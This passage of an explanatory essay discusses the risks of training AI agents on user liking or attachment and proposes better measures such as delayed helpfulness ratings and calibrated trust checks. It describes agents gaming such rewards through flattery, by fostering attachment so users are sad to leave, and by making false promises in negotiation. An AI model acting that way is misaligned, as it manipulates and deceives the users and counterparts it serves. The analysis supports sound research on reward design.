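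The case against rewarding liking or attachment is that both can rise while the user's interests suffer. The warmth study and the GPT-4o episode illustrate this for liking, since a pleasant agent can also be wrong or encourage a bad decision. Attachment seems an even worse target, because rewarding an agent whenever people want to continue also rewards it for making them sad to leave.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports a weaker version of this argument. It found more attachment but no benefit to wellbeing, and no average harm from relationship-seeking. The main drawback may have been the time participants spent, up to about three hours and twenty minutes over twenty conversations. Heavy users of a real product could lose far more time.

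A defender of relationship rewards could reply that the problem is when and how developers measure the relationship. For example, delayed ratings would have reduced the relationship-seeking chatbots' apparent advantage from 11 points to 4.

But delaying the rating isn't enough by itself, because the choice of question matters at least as much as the timing. After four weeks, people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, so a delayed rating of engagement would have rewarded those versions. Asking people whether they wanted more AI companionship would have rewarded them too, and waiting could make that problem worse, because repeated use builds attachment. Asking how helpful the chatbot was would have favored neither version at any point.

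Developers could also measure progress towards the user's own goals. Someone might say at the start that they want to sleep better or argue less with their brother, then report a month later whether this has happened. An agent couldn't earn this reward just by being pleasant to talk to. But it might still steer people towards goals that are easy to achieve, and someone's sleep can improve for reasons unrelated to the agent.

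Such measures are also too noisy to train on directly. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a wellbeing effect of 0.05 standard deviations. That might be feasible for comparing two finished agents, but not for scoring thousands of candidate replies. The results may also be biased by missing answers, because users who were unhappy enough to leave are probably the least likely to respond.

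In a negotiation, the relationship is with the other party, so the user's goals are the wrong way to measure it. A seller who believes a false promise may rate the buyer highly that evening but refuse to deal with them again a week later. Making the same seller a later offer would reveal this, but a judge who reads only the first conversation might miss it.

More trust isn't always better, so it needs a different kind of check. None of the four attachment measures in the trial by Kirk and colleagues (sadness at parting, feeling understood, reliance and self-disclosure) shows whether people trusted the chatbot when they should have. To find out, researchers could have an agent give some correct answers and some wrong ones, then count how often users accept each kind. An agent that makes people accept more of both has increased their trust without giving them better reason to trust it.
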